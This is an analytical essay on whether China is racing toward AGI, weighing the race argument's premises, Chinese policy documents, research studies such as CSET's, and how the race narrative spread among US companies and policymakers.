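# Is China racing toward AGI? The evidence and what it means for arguments about an AI race

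## The race argument and what it assumes about China

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The leading American AI companies are trying to build AGI, and since 2024 some people in and around the US government have argued that the United States must build it before China does. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that companies use this argument to ask for more energy infrastructure, an end to state AI laws and access to copyrighted data, arguing that America will otherwise lose the race.

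Part of the race argument is the factual claim that China will build AGI whatever the United States does. Testing it requires knowing what Chinese officials and companies want, what they have the resources to build, and how they would react if the United States held back.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, it runs as follows.

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.
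3. China will build it regardless of US restraint (the race premise).
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of haste.
5. So the United States should not slow down.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the view in roughly this form to argue against it. The paper takes the word "decisive" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Proponents think AGI would confer this advantage because it could automate most labour, including research. Economic and technological growth would then speed up, and technological superiority would lead to military superiority. Some proponents also expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI, so a lead of months could widen quickly. The paper argues that "race" is the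 wrong word without such an endpoint, since countries don't race to have the highest GDP, and one that falls behind on GDP can catch up later.

The fourth premise is that an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage would be worse than the dangers of haste, since it could make its rule permanent and extend it abroad. Many proponents grant that haste is dangerous and that badly designed AGI might escape human control.

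How far the argument for racing relies on China also racing depends on how one ranks the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does (4 against 3 if the rival holds back, 2 against 0 if it races), so on this ranking the argument for racing holds whether or not China is racing.

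Someone who says "we would gladly slow down if China did" ranks the outcomes differently, with mutual restraint first. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone 3, the other values stay the same, and *p* is the probability that China races. Racing is then worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − *p*, and holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*), so racing is better only if *p* is above one third. That threshold depends on the chosen numbers, but in general racing is better if *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the loss from racing when the rival holds back and *b* is the loss from holding back when the rival races. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would end everything worth having will therefore race on slight evidence about China, while someone more afraid of haste will want much more.

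Because the claim is that China would race "regardless", the relevant *p* is the chance that China would race even after the United States had held back. If Chinese leaders would race partly because Americans do, evidence of a Chinese sprint today is weaker support for that claim than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's own conduct affects whether its opponent races.

### Three people and bodies who have used it

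Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave one of the fullest statements of the race argument in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected AGI as soon as 2027, followed by superintelligence. By AGI he meant, in Lawfare's summary, AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological edge of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. He thought the advantage from superintelligence would hold even against nuclear weapons.

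Aschenbrenner's claim about China, though, is a forecast. He expects the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to make extraordinary efforts "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", outbuilding the United States in power and data centres and stealing American algorithms. He writes that he does not know the Party's intentions, and that Americans should plan on the assumption of an all-out Chinese effort. That may be prudent, but it is not evidence that the effort exists. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could too easily break out of it, but he does allow for the United States to slow down. He wants it to have a lead of about two years so that it can use some of that time for safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical moment.

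The race argument reached Congress in November 2024 in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a top defence-priority rating for their supplies. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. The recommendation itself includes no evidence that China has such a programme. A freelance journalist made the same criticism in The Obsolete Newsletter the day the report came out, calling the evidence "threadbare".

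OpenAI has used the race argument for commercial ends. In March 2025, it wrote to the White House science office that the CCP was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking (OpenAI, 2025). It therefore argued for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material. It counted 781 proposed state AI bills that year and reasoned that state laws bind American companies more easily than Chinese ones. In October, it wrote to the same office again, this time linking the American lead to energy supply (OpenAI, 2025).

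OpenAI stood to gain from every one of these measures, which is a reason to check the claim about China but not to assume it is false. The 2030 date probably comes from a 2017 Chinese government plan, which aimed for leadership in AI generally. Leading the world in AI is a different ambition from building AGI, and the March letter moves between the two without argument.

### AGI, superintelligence and "super intelligence"

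Such slippage is common, partly because the terms are loosely defined. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Chinese executives sometimes mean much less by the term. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, quotes Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu describing AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also ambiguous. Translators render it as "AGI" or as "general-purpose AI", and a chatbot that handles many kinds of task already counts as general-purpose AI.

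On 29 September 2026 President Trump added a new source of confusion in English by signing Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute, and for now the new term has the same meaning in federal law as the old one. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The definition covers film recommenders. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact.

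People in Washington still use the older sense. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that six days before the order, two progressive members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence, by which they meant a particular type of AI. Meanwhile VOA, the US government's broadcaster, wrote in October 2026 that Chinese guidelines promote wider "SI adoption" across industry, though the guidelines concern ordinary AI in factories and consumer products. A reader who knew only the technical sense could mistake VOA's sentence for proof that Beijing has a superintelligence programme.

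### Four claims inside "China is racing"

"China is racing to AGI" combines at least four claims, each of which can be true while the others are false: that the Chinese state aims at AGI, that Chinese companies aim at it, that one or the other treats it as an urgent contest to be first, and that one or the other could achieve it.

Strong evidence that the Chinese state is aiming for AGI would include leadership documents that clearly refer to AGI, and spending to match. General spending on technology is weak evidence because it can serve other goals. In a staged debate over the evidence available in early 2025, ChinaTalk gives the example of a $47 billion state semiconductor fund, which a government pursuing AGI would want, but so would one worried about its phone makers or missiles. A decision to combine scattered chips, money and researchers into one programme would be stronger evidence.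 ChinaTalk lists this and a change of tone in public statements as developments that could signal a shift.

Companies show what they want through their research, their hiring and how they spend money that could have gone to products. Founders' statements are also some evidence. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI." But ambitious statements are easy to make and help with recruiting, and even a sincere founder speaks only for his company. A company can want AGI while its government mainly wants better factories. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke draw a similar distinction between China's top leaders and the policy advisers around them.

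Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an actor as racing only if the wish to reach AGI before others is the main reason for what it does in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. By this definition, a government content to have AGI by mid-century is not racing. Neither is a fast follower, a developer that matches each of the leader's capabilities soon afterward, partly by learning from the leader's work, if it has no plan to take the lead. Delays that officials choose are good evidence of how urgently they want AGI, because they show what officials are unwilling to give up for speed. In 2023, Baidu had a chatbot ready to demonstrate in March but waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license a public release, which suggests that officials cared more about control than speed at the time.

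Whether anyone in China could build AGI is a question about chips, electricity, talent, model performance and the security of American laboratories. Aschenbrenner's discussion of China is nearly all about this capability, and he assumes the intent to build AGI. ChinaTalk's essay is "strictly on intent, not capability". So the two do not contradict each other, although people cite them on opposite sides of the debate.

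In practice, too, the same evidence can suggest that China lacks either the intent to race or the capability. In early 2025 nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 AI chips, as American companies were. ChinaTalk's "Believer" attributes this to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and argues that China would build such clusters if it had the chips. Its "Skeptic" replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but left them spread over many small, half-idle sites, because no investor believed in AGI enough to gather them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at what companies do when chips become available.

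The race argument assumes only that someone in China would build AGI, which is a weaker claim than that China is racing toward it. A Chinese company could build AGI by improving its commercial models year after year, without trying to beat anyone. Showing that China is not racing therefore does not quite show that China would not build AGI.

### How to weigh Chinese official sources

Much of the evidence on intent consists of Chinese documents that differ a good deal in authority, though English-language writers often quote them all as "China says". The table is ordered roughly from most to least authoritative, but where the two Party publications rank depends on who signs the text.

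| Document | Who stands behind it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout (the official summary of a meeting) | The Party's top leadership, about two dozen people | The agreed line, usually in a few general phrases |
| State Council opinion, sometimes issued jointly with the Party's Central Committee | China's cabinet | Goals and tasks for the whole government |
| Ministry notice | One ministry | How officials read the line, and what they fund |
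| Article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal | Depends on the byline | The leader's own position if Xi Jinping signs it; otherwise, views the Party is willing to print |
| *People's Daily* commentary | The Party's newspaper, or an outside contributor | An explanation or promotion of existing policy |
| Adviser's article or speech | The adviser | What leaders may be hearing, which they may ignore |

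A more authoritative Chinese policy document isn't necessarily more useful, because higher bodies tend to use vaguer language and leave lower bodies to fill in the meaning. According to VOA, for example, the October 2026 guidelines from the Party leadership and the State Council set a direction and leave standards and enforcement to the agencies.

An episode from 2023 shows how to use the list. That spring a Politburo readout called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This was the first time the top leaders had used the term, and the readout did not specify which of its two meanings they intended. A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* op-ed referred back to the meeting and explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialised AI. The industry ministry then listed it as a focus area in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots,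 for projects that envisaged data centres of just 1,024 chips. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that nobody in the leadership believed in AGI, but that goes too far, because an op-ed cannot settle what the Politburo meant. Still, the op-ed and the small scale of the projects in the ministry's notice make the modest reading more likely for 2023, even though the notice ranks below the readout.

Where an article appears can also make its author seem more authoritative than he is. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* about a transition "from weak AI to strong AI". His article is evidence that a well-connected scientist holds this view and that the Party's newspaper was willing to print it, but it is not a statement of policy.

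A vice premier who says that China will not join in unrestrained international competition may be describing policy or reassuring a foreign audience. Budgets and instructions to ministries are better evidence of which he is doing. None of these documents could rule out a secret programme, but a large one would still need chips, power and engineers in quantities that are hard to hide. Anyone looking for one therefore has to examine company accounts and data centres as well as Party texts.

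## The case that China is racing toward AGI

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an October 2025 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that applications and AGI belong to a single state strategy. Chinese AI policy is full of plans for factories, robots and public services, and foreign commentators often conclude from this that Beijing wants useful applications more than AGI, which the article calls a misreading. William Hannas, once the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources, reaches a similar conclusion from scientific papers and local projects, writing with Huey-Meei Chang and other co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argue that Chinese scientists are pursuing AGI by several routes, so counting only large language models and chips misses part of the effort.

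### Two pillars of one strategy

In Jamestown's account, the Party wants breakthroughs in general models and wide deployment across the economy, and each supports the other. Deployment brings commercial returns and economic growth, which help keep the Party legitimate. Frontier research brings self-reliance and could eventually give China an AGI under its own control. The state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards for evaluating models, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products. If this is right, a plan to put AI in every factory doesn't show that China is indifferent to AGI.

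The article's evidence begins with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed general AI among its topics for theoretical research. Beijing set up an institute dedicated to general AI in 2020, and in 2023 issued measures to pool computing power, fund work on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in general AI. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme covering embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence, and the same month Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. An industry ministry meeting followed in June, and in August the state launched AI Plus, a programme for spreading AI through the economy. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that AGI is now a "top-priority project".

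The last steps of the case are the weakest. The June meeting told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". Here "general" means that a model has many uses rather than being built for one industry, and such a model can fall far short of human ability. AI Plus also promotes agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Jamestown infers that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but "applied AGI" is Jamestown's term, and agents can be limited to simple tasks such as booking train tickets.

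The article is also inconsistent about when the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, appeared in policy. It says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term, but the passage it quotes from the 2017 plan contains it. The term's appearance there supports Jamestown's case, but only slightly, because the plan uses it for a topic in mathematical theory. Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo did not use the term, yet Jamestown says that the speech presupposed AGI ambitions. Treating a speech that never mentions AGI as evidence of the goal makes it hard to see what could count against it.

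The local programmes are ambiguous too. The newsletter High Capacity argues that Beijing's 2023 measures use "AI" and the term for AGI almost interchangeably, and offer the usual support for computing, data, models and applications. The competitions also look like ordinary industrial policy. Inner Mongolia's drew more than 120 enterprises, and Anhui offered subsidies to winning projects that settled in the province.

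Beijing's measures, though, go beyond large models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that four of the five items in the relevant part deal with large models, while the fifth calls for new paths to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired systems. Officials who meant only chatbots would have had little need for the fifth item.

Jamestown could also reply that the technology matters more than the label. American companies are trying to reach AGI by improving general-purpose models, so a government that supplies computing power and data for such models is helping its own companies move toward AGI, whatever it calls the goal. This gives some support to the race premise, but it doesn't show that AGI is a top priority of the state.

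So the two-pillars argument shows that an emphasis on applications doesn't imply indifference to AGI, but it doesn't show that China is pursuing AGI. A government could have issued AI Plus whether it wanted AGI or productivity growth. Jamestown expects the state to set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the deployment of agents. Targets for capability would be evidence for its view, whereas targets for deployment would fit either goal.

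### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The translation problem hardly arises with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city set up in 2020, because its founder, Zhu Songchun, plainly uses "general AI" to mean human-level intelligence. Zhu, a computer vision specialist, ran a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles for 18 years, with several grants from the US Defense Department, before he moved back to China. Beijing's Party committee and government supported his institute, as did the national ministries of science and education. Peking and Tsinghua universities are its partners. In October 2022 it began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI.

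BIGAI says it aims to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a person. Zhu's slogan for the method is "small data, big tasks". Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, whereas he wants an agent that learns by acting in a real or simulated environment and can then take on many kinds of task. The agent also needs values, both to give it reasons to explore and to limit what it learns and does. CSET's researchers say these values are partly meant to protect the Party's priorities.

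Zhu founded BIGAI on the premise that language models are a dead end. He compares China's achievements with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon, and says the models lack a cognitive architecture and cannot reason about causes. Hannas and colleagues show that several other prominent researchers in China share some of his doubts. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences works on spiking neural networks, which imitate the timing of signals between brain cells. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, expects further gains from larger models but thinks human-level AI will have to be "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun, who founded another Beijing AI institute, lists three paths to AGI: models trained on big data, embodied models and emulation of the brain. These criticisms date from early 2025 or before, and language models have improved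 a good deal since.

People on both sides of the debate cite this scepticism. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers think current methods are probably inadequate for AGI, and count this among the reasons to think China is not racing. CSET's researchers think similar doubts are why China supports several approaches at once. The two readings are compatible, since a scientist may want AGI but see no great hurry because they doubt that language models will produce it.

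The other routes matter more if Zhu is right that AGI can come from small amounts of data and a better design. US limits on chip sales would then do less to hold China back, and comparisons of language models would understate its progress. If he is wrong, China's only national laboratory for general AI has been working on an approach that won't produce AGI.

### What CSET counted

The most systematic evidence for a broad research effort is in CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), which was meant to find out whether Chinese scientists who claimed to be working toward general AI were really doing the research. The paper describes itself as a "one-shot" local effort to show that outsiders can track such work.

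The researchers began with a list of abilities that AI systems lacked and that might come from imitating human cognition, such as memory, common sense, planning and learning from few examples. They sorted these into a dozen categories, wrote search terms for each in Chinese and English, and used them to search large databases of scholarly papers from 2018 to 2022, finding about 500 documents. They removed pure neuroscience and scored the rest. A paper earned two points if their expert judged it significant, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, funding from a national body, many citations and many downloads. About a third of the papers reached the three-point threshold, and the team searched for other work by their authors. Further searches covered leading scientists, funding codes, research institutes and conferences. Several rounds of pruning left 850 papers.

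More than 2,000 people wrote the papers. CSET recorded authors from 370 Chinese institutions, led by Peking University with 153 papers, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation with 152 and Tsinghua with 139. BIGAI came ninth with 39, though it had existed for only about half the period. CSET attributes 70% of the papers to five institutions in Beijing, but the true share is probably lower, because CSET added up the institutions' separate totals and so counted a paper twice if it had authors at two of them.

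CSET concludes that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously". The study shows that many capable scientists were working on problems that an AGI project would have to solve. It can't show what share of Chinese AI research this was, because the team excluded thousands of papers on routine applications, which far outnumbered the rest. The team also didn't run the same search on another country's papers. Memory, perception and robot navigation are standard topics in computer science, so a search of American papers would presumably turn up hundreds as well. Only 61 of the 850 papers discussed AGI in general rather than a particular technical problem.

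The authors also acknowledge that their choice of papers relied on expert judgements that nobody outside the team can reproduce, and that modelling human cognition may not be the quickest or most likely path to AGI. The study period also ends just as ChatGPT appeared, and generative models were not a focus, so it provides little evidence of how Chinese researchers responded. For their later study of Chinese criticisms of language models, Hannas and colleagues found 78 papers since 2021 that mentioned both AGI and language models. Their expert picked out 24 as examples of work on problems that keep such models from becoming general.

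### Wuhan and the robots

The group's more recent work looks at what Chinese institutes are building. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) say outright that China and the United States are racing to build AGI, and that the Chinese government shares this goal with DeepSeek and other companies. They think foreigners have overlooked an important part of the race in Wuhan, an industrial city about 700 miles from Beijing.

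In 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to bring AI into the city's science, industry and commerce. In 2022 Peking University opened an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people based on data about individuals, groups and public services. City officials could use it to test policies, track the movement of crowds and get early warning of trouble. Zhu presented version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024.

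The developers expect a feedback loop to link deployment to AGI. AI that deals with all of a city's life would learn things it could not learn from internet text. As it improved, it would become more useful to the city and so be exposed to more of that life. If this worked, deployment would be a way to build AGI, which is a stronger claim than Jamestown's that deployment and frontier research support each other.

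The study provides much stronger evidence of the plan than of any progress toward AGI. Hannas and colleagues give no budget for the simulator and report no test in which it showed general abilities. A city government would have uses for it, including surveillance, even if it never developed such abilities. Wuhan's AI computing centre quadrupled its capacity between 2021 and September 2024, but by then it was serving about 300 companies, so it was not reserved for AGI. The prediction that the system will spread across China relies largely on an institute's slogan about "serving the whole country" and on how often Chinese technology programmes begin with local trials, at least two of which were in Wuhan.

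*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to robots. Embodied AI learns by sensing and acting in the physical world or a simulation of it. One example in the paper is a factory where mobile robots switch between building sports cars and light trucks, record every interaction with objects and people, share the data and improve as they work. In theory, a robot that learns this way is less likely to make things up than a language model, because the results of its actions show when it is wrong.

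At least one Chinese document explicitly ties this work to AGI. A guide to grading embodied systems, issued by the National Library of Standards in October 2024, has AGI as its final stage. The field has also attracted money and political support. In February 2025, Beijing's city government announced plans to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and develop a local industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). The 100 billion yuan is the hoped-for size of the industry, not a research budget.

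Other analysts agree that robots matter greatly to Beijing but explain the interest differently. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that Beijing expects "true AI dominance" to come from systems that can operate on their own in the physical world, which could mean selling the best robots. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the analyst Kyle Chan treated integrating AI into the physical world as one of several races that Chinese policymakers care about more than AGI. CSET's researchers consider the same robots part of the pursuit of AGI, since China's leading scientists and policymakers see "no contradiction" between practical applications and AGI.

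The scientists' statements support CSET here, since many of those quoted in the study call embodiment an important or even necessary step toward AGI. It is less clear that the officials who fund robots do so for that reason. Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment will not lead to AGI automatically, and that much of the research may simply produce more useful robots.

### Urgency and secrecy

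All these studies offer little evidence of urgency. They identify no budget for AGI separate from AI in general, and no date by which the state wants to achieve AGI. Jamestown cites the AI Plus milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, but describes them only as "AGI-linked".

A defender of the racing view can answer that a government would hide its most important programme. CSET similarly notes that countries do not usually share strategic research and that publications may give an incomplete picture. Secrecy is also more plausible for the routes that CSET emphasises, since a brain-inspired project that succeeded with little data might need few chips and leave little evidence. China has been quite open about its interest in general AI, even naming a national laboratory after it, but it could still conceal how much it is spending.

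Secrecy is not evidence of a crash programme. It might explain why we can't see one, but we would also see nothing if there were no programme. CSET warns that such guesswork can mislead, citing the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles. CSET gives this as a reason for both countries to keep their research open to each other.

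A more recent assessment, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), accepts part of the racing case. Its author, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies four interpretations of what China is doing and finds that the truth is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. He takes the possibility of a Chinese AGI seriously enough to recommend an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop it. He thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, as Jamestown's reading would suggest, but writes that it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. If he is right, China is moving in the direction that Jamestown and CSET describe but is not yet racing to build AGI first.

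## The case that China is not racing toward AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, thinks the story of a race between the United States and China to build AGI is misleading. In his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he calls it plausible that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, which is close to the second premise of the race argument (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). But he disputes that China is competing for that advantage.

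In September 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI strategy, wrote in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to AGI and citing China as the justification. They saw no sign that China was investing heavily in an AGI version of the Manhattan Project. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it.

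### Development goals and three other races

Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh think China's leaders want AI mainly for long-term development. China's growth has relied on cheap exports, and the government hopes that wider use of AI will help the economy move on from them. In 2024 Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that, in the two authors' judgement, matched the best Western ones. Beijing then promoted adoption more heavily, whereas a government bent on AGI might have given the laboratories large sums of money. A law of April 2025 also promised private companies stronger rights, which the authors see as part of a possible shift away from state-led innovation. That counts against a state-run AGI project but counts for little against a race led by companies, which could use their new freedom to pursue AGI.

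Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026, "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI." He thinks they treat AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve many industries and public services. In *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings in 2026, he describes Chinese developers as competing more on efficiency, adoption and physical integration than on AGI.

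Efficiency means getting more out of limited computing power. Many Chinese models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and Alibaba stores parameters as less precise numbers, which can halve the memory a model needs. To win adoption, companies give away open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and sell services around them. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Physical integration means building AI into robots, driverless taxis and phones whose assistants operate apps for the user. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025.

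Chan attributes these priorities partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. The shortage makes intent harder to infer, because a company that lacks the resources for the American approach may still have the same goal. He told Congress that Chinese laboratories turned to efficiency to keep pace with American ones, so their efficiency is weak evidence of a different goal. Giving models away seems to be stronger evidence because it helps rivals, but it isn't conclusive, since DeepSeek does it too and its founder says he wants AGI.

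Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip is stronger evidence. Chan writes that after Washington relaxed its controls on the chip, Beijing limited imports to favour its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought AGI would be decisive, would probably have let the chips in. Chinese officials could answer that relying on American chips is dangerous in a long contest, but officials who reason that way are not in much of a hurry.

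The view also has support on the American right. AEI (2025), a conservative think tank, reported that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why AI had not done more to destabilise US-China relations. Krejsa said that if Xi Jinping believed what some American laboratories say about AI, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. AEI answers that Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI in the near term than about AGI. Xi might also be calm because he expects China to catch up.

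### ChinaTalk's debate

In April 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", partly about what DeepSeek's success had changed. Within weeks of that success, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Believer calls this serious state recognition. The Skeptic replies that leaders meet many technology companies, and that hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang and Li supposedly discussed the government's annual work report. That report later promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones but included no push for AGI.

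The Believer and the Skeptic also disagree about a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. The Believer sees its size as a sign of commitment. The Skeptic points out that it also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks avoid speculative research. The Believer has a stronger argument that Chinese thinkers who worry about existential risk from AGI must believe AGI is possible, and the Skeptic doesn't answer it. This argument shows that some influential people take AGI seriously, but not that they want to hurry toward it.

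ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and noted that AI was one of many technologies they were backing. Its verdict on companies was more mixed, because some founders dream of AGI while investors waver. It also criticised its own question for treating China as a single actor.

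ChinaTalk asked whether Chinese leaders thought AGI was likely within years rather than decades, and whether they were acting on that belief. Its verdict therefore doesn't rule out a slower effort to develop AGI.

### The signs of a race

Because these authors do not find the things they would expect a race to produce, they infer that China is not racing. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, treats centralised computing power as necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI in Silicon Valley's sense. Together, the authors look for four signs of a race.

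| Sign | What would count | What the authors report |
|---|---|---|
| A central AGI project | A state programme with AGI as its stated goal | ChinaTalk found none in early 2025; Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2026, but for making chips |
| Pooled chips | The state or investors gathering scattered AI chips into a few very large clusters | Transformer reports no concerted government move to do this as of 2026 |
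| Concentrated funding | Large sums for AGI research in particular | ChinaTalk found money spread across many uses of AI, and leading laboratories with far less than their American rivals |
| Short timelines in official speech | Leaders saying that AGI is years away, not decades | ChinaTalk found no clear evidence of this in early 2025 |

The test is better at detecting a race led by a government than one led by companies. The US government would also have failed much of it in 2024. It had no Manhattan Project for AGI, which is why the commission that wanted one recommended it, yet American companies were already racing with private money and their own data centres. The lack of a government project in China doesn't show whether DeepSeek or Alibaba is racing. The useful signs of a race between companies are pooled chips and concentrated funding.

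The test is also most useful if the American companies are right that AGI will come from huge clusters of chips. It would miss the work on robots and brain-inspired designs that CSET's researchers emphasise.

According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of commentary on China's latest five-year plan, the plan gives central planners more say over where computing centres go, partly because local officials had wasted money on centres that nobody needed. This authority would make it easier to pool chips later, but its stated purpose for now is to avoid waste, so it is not a sign that China is racing toward AGI.

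### How the race story spread in Washington

The Transformer article offers an explanation for why the story of a race is popular if China isn't racing. It dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its AI plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon sponsored an article in The Atlantic that ranked the contest equal to or above the space race. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

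Other companies stood to gain in different ways from warning about Chinese competition. Testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. This doesn't prove that the warnings caused the spending.

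In these years the argument was mostly about AI in general. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Washington's concern about the misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China in 2021 and 2022, including the fear that China might reach AGI first. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, senior Biden administration officials grew more worried about AGI. Policy circles adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever reached it first permanent dominance.

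Many of the people behind this version had no product to sell. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, and several former CSET staff helped design the export controls. The Transformer article accepts that some advocates were sincere. Others had mixed motives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, started an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion.

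Companies have used the race most persistently to argue against regulation. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race while its chief executive campaigned against state AI laws. Politicians of both parties have adopted the language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who testified at the same hearing, asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical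 of the industry, calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage.

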